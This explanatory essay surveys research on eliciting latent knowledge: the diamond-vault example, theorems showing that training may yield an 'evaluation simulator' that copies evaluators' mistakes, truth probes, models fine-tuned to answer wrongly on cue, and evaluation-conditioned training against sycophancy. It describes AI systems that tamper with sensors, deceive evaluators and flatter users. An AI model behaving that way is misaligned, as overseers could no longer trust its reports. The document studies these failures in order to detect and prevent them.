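"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a model that predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes a given series of actions. People can't follow the actions, so they judge the predicted video, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good. But a video can also look good because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict such a video correctly, the model must in some sense represent the tampering.

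The researchers consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two very different reporters could answer these cases correctly. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

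| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering with the camera | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters are right whenever people can provide a correct label, so they have the same training loss. If people mislabel any examples, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

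Better labels can rule out some reporters that simulate a person, but not all of them. Suppose people could think of 100 ways to hack the camera. One person secretly uses one of them and labels the result, while another watches the video, checks for a few of the others, and notices nothing. Training on the first person's label penalizes a reporter that simulates the second. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks for all 100 would still get every label right, and it would miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows. AI assistants would extend what people can label, but teaching people a fact might take far more computation than the predictor needed to learn it.

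### Honesty in a causal model

Friedl and colleagues turned the problem into theorems. They speak of an evaluation simulator instead of a human simulator, because the evaluator needn't be a person. They describe the situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows show what influences what. In their example of an agent that reviews code, the main variables are:

- *Y*, whether the code is correct
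- *D*, the agent's answer
- *E*, a human engineer's verdict on the code
- *U*, the agent's reward, which is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise

The truth affects the reward only through the engineer's verdict. The agent's own model of these relationships may differ from the true one.

An honest answer is the most probable value under the agent's own model, so the agent may still think it is probably wrong. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 35% and fog 25%, the honest answer is "sunshine".

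An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or has a wrong model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes lack the information to make the right call. Another referee may have perfect linesmen but make wrong calls because he mistakenly believes that someone has bribed them.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both kinds of error. The agent's observations must determine the answer, so that an accurate model would give the truth a probability of 1. The agent must also be very capable, because an earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt shows that such an agent's model of the world is close to the accurate one. If its probabilities are off by less than ½, it gives the true answer a probability above ½, so the honest answer is the true one.

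Rewarding true answers might produce an honest agent, but the evaluator can only reward answers it recognizes as true, and training covers only some situations.

### A thousand pieces of code

Suppose the engineer judges 1,000 programs correctly. A capable honest agent and a capable evaluation simulator then give the same 1,000 answers and earn the same reward. Both then judge 200 harder programs, of which 120 work and 80 don't, and the engineer would miss the fault in 50 of the 80. If the honest agent can detect every fault, it is right about all 200, while the simulator is right about only 150 because it makes the same 50 mistakes the engineer would.

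The 1,000 labels give no reason to expect one agent rather than the other. Theorem 5.2 generalizes this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favor one agent over another that does equally well in training, the method may produce the evaluation simulator.

Theorem 5.1 is about mistakes in the training labels. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 programs share a subtle fault, and the engineer approves some of these, but nobody can predict which.

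| Faulty programs the engineer approves | Honest agent's reward | Evaluation simulator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 of 20 | 992 | 992 |
| 12 of 20 | 988 | 992 |

If the engineer approves eight of the 20 faulty programs, his most likely verdict on each is "faulty", so both agents give that answer. If he approves 12, his most likely verdict is "correct". The simulator then says "correct" about all 20 and matches him 12 times, while the honest agent matches him only eight times. Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable and prove that, when they exist, every agent with the highest possible expected reward is dishonest. Consistent mistakes are therefore much more harmful than occasional random ones. However, training rarely reaches the highest possible reward, so a real agent might not copy all of the consistent mistakes.

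### How much the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training *may* produce the simulator. It gives no probability, so it would still hold if 99% of training runs produced honest agents. By definition, a method is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it may output either one. Most of the proof shows that both agents are optimal in training. It then follows almost immediately that the method may output the simulator, in the sense that developers can't rule it out. The abstract omits the premise that the method is indifferent and states that no strategy based only on behavior produces an honest agent with certainty.

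Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, so in practice training probably favors either honesty or simulating the evaluator, but it is unclear which is simpler. An honest agent can use the beliefs it already has, while a simulator also needs a model of the evaluator. But a language model has already learned a lot about what people say and believe, so it may have most of that model from the start.

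The theorems also assume that feedback depends only on behavior. In this framework, an agent is a rule for how to behave in each situation, so two systems that always behave alike are the same agent, whatever happens inside them. The framework doesn't cover training that rewards a model for what its activations show, which Friedl and colleagues leave to future work. It also doesn't cover probes, because they read a model without training it.

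A third assumption is that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables. The vault's predictor might instead represent what is at each point in space, without a variable for the diamond's location. It might also use concepts that people don't have. Dropping this assumption wouldn't help the developers, because a question might then have no counterpart in the agent's model, which would make it unclear what an honest answer is. The theorems show a problem even when the developers and the agent share their concepts.

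### What looking inside can settle

Christiano and colleagues had already considered using more than a reporter's behavior. They looked for properties of its computation that would favor the direct translator, and then, for each one, tried to find a case where that property would not favor it.

| Favor reporters that | Why this might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Are simple | A translator needs a dictionary, while a simulator needs a whole model of a person | The predictor is so complex that the dictionary is longer than the model of a person |
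| Compute little | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | A quick simulation of a person is enough for the training cases |
| Use early steps of the prediction | The theft comes before its effects on the video | It is clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether one will happen |
| Work with few other predictors | A translator depends on the details of one predictor | A simulator checks which predictor it has and gives nonsense answers with any other |
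| Give consistent answers in similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | A simulator also works out which answers will look consistent |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses favoring reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could pass this test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

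These counterexamples describe possible models and don't show that actual models work this way. If a current language model represents truth along a single direction, a translator needs only a few thousand numbers, far fewer than a model of a person would need. But the language model may also represent the evaluator's opinion along a single direction. Both are then equally simple to read, so a preference for simple reporters doesn't help.

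Suppose a search of the activations in the code example finds two features, *F* and *G*, that both match all 1,000 labels but disagree about 50 of the 200 harder programs. We can find these disagreements without labels, and they prove that the features are different, but they don't show which one represents truth. *F* could represent truth and *G* the engineer's opinion, or the reverse, and the activations would be the same either way. More unlabeled programs would produce more disagreements without showing which feature is which.

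The engineer's own verdicts on the harder programs would provide some of the missing information, even though many of them are wrong. If *G* reproduces his mistakes, it represents his opinion. We could then conclude that *F* represents the truth only if we had ruled out every other candidate, such as what a more careful engineer would say.

### A short list of candidates

Burns expects a model to have few features that behave like truth, although Farquhar and colleagues doubt it. In his 2022 post, he argued that representing whether text is true, and whether people would think so, helps a model predict text. Representing what Bill Gates in particular would think would rarely help, unless the prompt mentions him. A search without labels could then list all the truth-like features, and choosing among them would take little information. He usually imagined one to three bits, enough to choose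 among two to eight candidates, and thought that even 10 bits, or 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different.

A few labels could supply these bits, as the earlier calculation showed, but only on questions where the candidates disagree and people know the answer. Burns therefore suggested a way to choose without labels. On questions about which people have no idea, the feature for what a human would say should favor no answer, while the feature for the model's own belief may strongly favor one. The questions have to be chosen well, because people are often confident and wrong. The method is also better at separating the model's belief from what people already believe than from what they would accept. An evaluator with no opinion might still approve a confident, well-argued answer, and a feature that tracks approval would then strongly favor that answer too.

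Compiling the list may also be difficult. Burns proposed finding one feature and then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, but truth and human opinion are correlated. Across the 200 harder programs, the correlation between whether the code works and whether the engineer approves it is 0.51. A search that found the engineer's opinion first and then excluded any feature correlated with it would miss truth.

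The list also has to contain the model's belief. Burns suspected that the language models of 2022 represented roughly what a human would say is true and nothing more. He thought there was about a 75% to 80% chance that much more capable models would represent truth in a similar way, perhaps after small changes to their training or prompts.

### Models that give wrong answers on cue

In an early experiment, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*) tested whether probes can find the right answer in models that have learned to give a wrong one. They fine-tuned 96 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In one task, models learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

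In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output agree, so a probe trained there could learn to detect either one. When these probes were tested on Bob's prompts, the ones in middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, even though the model's output would have fit the training labels equally well.

The hardest test used the most difficult quarter of Bob's questions. Following Bob's errors gave an AUROC of about 0.53 for the truth, while a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts reached about 0.87. The researchers measured how much of this gap other probes recovered:

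| Probe | Training examples | Share of gap recovered | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled, on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% | 0.58 |
| Principal component | All questions | 36% | 0.65 |

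The label-free methods recovered over half of the gap when trained only on Alice's questions, but much less when Bob's were included. Knowing where the model is truthful is therefore useful weak supervision, even when no question is labeled. The researchers also used correct answers to choose each probe's sign.

They had more success detecting when the model's output shouldn't be trusted. They recorded how probes in all the layers usually responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts where the probes responded unusually. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. This method doesn't require identifying which feature represents truth, although it may also flag unusual but honest answers.

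These models' beliefs may have been easier to detect than those of a model that had really learned to predict what its evaluator would accept. The same fine-tuning taught them both the correct answers and Bob's errors. Those errors followed simple rules, and a name in the prompt marked when to make them, whereas a model that has learned its evaluator's blind spots needs no such marker.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran a related test on Llama 3.3 70B, using 15 historical characters. They trained truth probes with labels and scaled them so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of falsehoods that the character believed by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised it by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a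 model harmful in unrelated situations, raised the score of falsehoods about historical evils by 0.28.

| Training | Change in probe score | How often the model defended a falsehood when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

A model can play a character convincingly while the probe's truth reading stays almost the same, but some kinds of training change that reading too. The probe was trained on facts that people today agree on, so it may not distinguish current beliefs from the truth, even though it can distinguish them from Darwin's beliefs. This limitation matters because an AI system's evaluators are people living today, or models that learned from them.

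### Asking the simulator for a better evaluator

Training may produce an evaluation simulator, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to change which evaluator it simulates. Each training prompt includes a description of whoever will judge the answer. When people later use the model, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator instead. If the model has learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would approve, it should then give the truth as best it knows it.

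In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on political answers written from four partisan viewpoints, naming the viewpoint in each prompt. They then asked the model for answers that an unbiased evaluator would approve. It treated opposing requests even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training on the same answers without the viewpoints named. The original model, which had no partisan training, scored 82.0% on the same instruction, so naming the viewpoints prevented about half of the drop caused by the biased data.

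The other experiment is closer to the problem of honesty. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model labels the answer correct or incorrect. When the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for labeling the answer incorrect and *s* for labeling it correct. The value of *s* varies between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt gives it as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. The final test uses a stated level of 0%, which never occurs in training.

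| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Mismatched descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

False agreement appears to be measured as a share of all answers, and about half of the users' answers were wrong, so the untrained model agreed with nearly every wrong one. The 21.6% average combines two outcomes, since the model learned to follow the descriptions in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three.

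This test is easier than it sounds because telling the truth already gets a higher reward than agreeing whenever *s* is below 1, meaning the stated level is below 67%. This was true of half the training examples, so the model only had to extend a pattern already in its training data. The comparison is also less demanding than it looks, because *s* averages exactly 1. A model without access to the level therefore gets the same average reward whether it corrects a wrong answer or agrees with it, which may explain why training without descriptions changed almost nothing.

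Harris and colleagues themselves raise the more basic objection that the model might use the description only as a clue to which real evaluator is judging it. Because no perfect evaluator exists, the model might ignore a description of one and go on simulating the fallible people or programs it knows about. They expect the description to have at least some influence but remain uncertain. Their experiments can't settle this for latent knowledge, because the evaluator in the addition task knew every answer.
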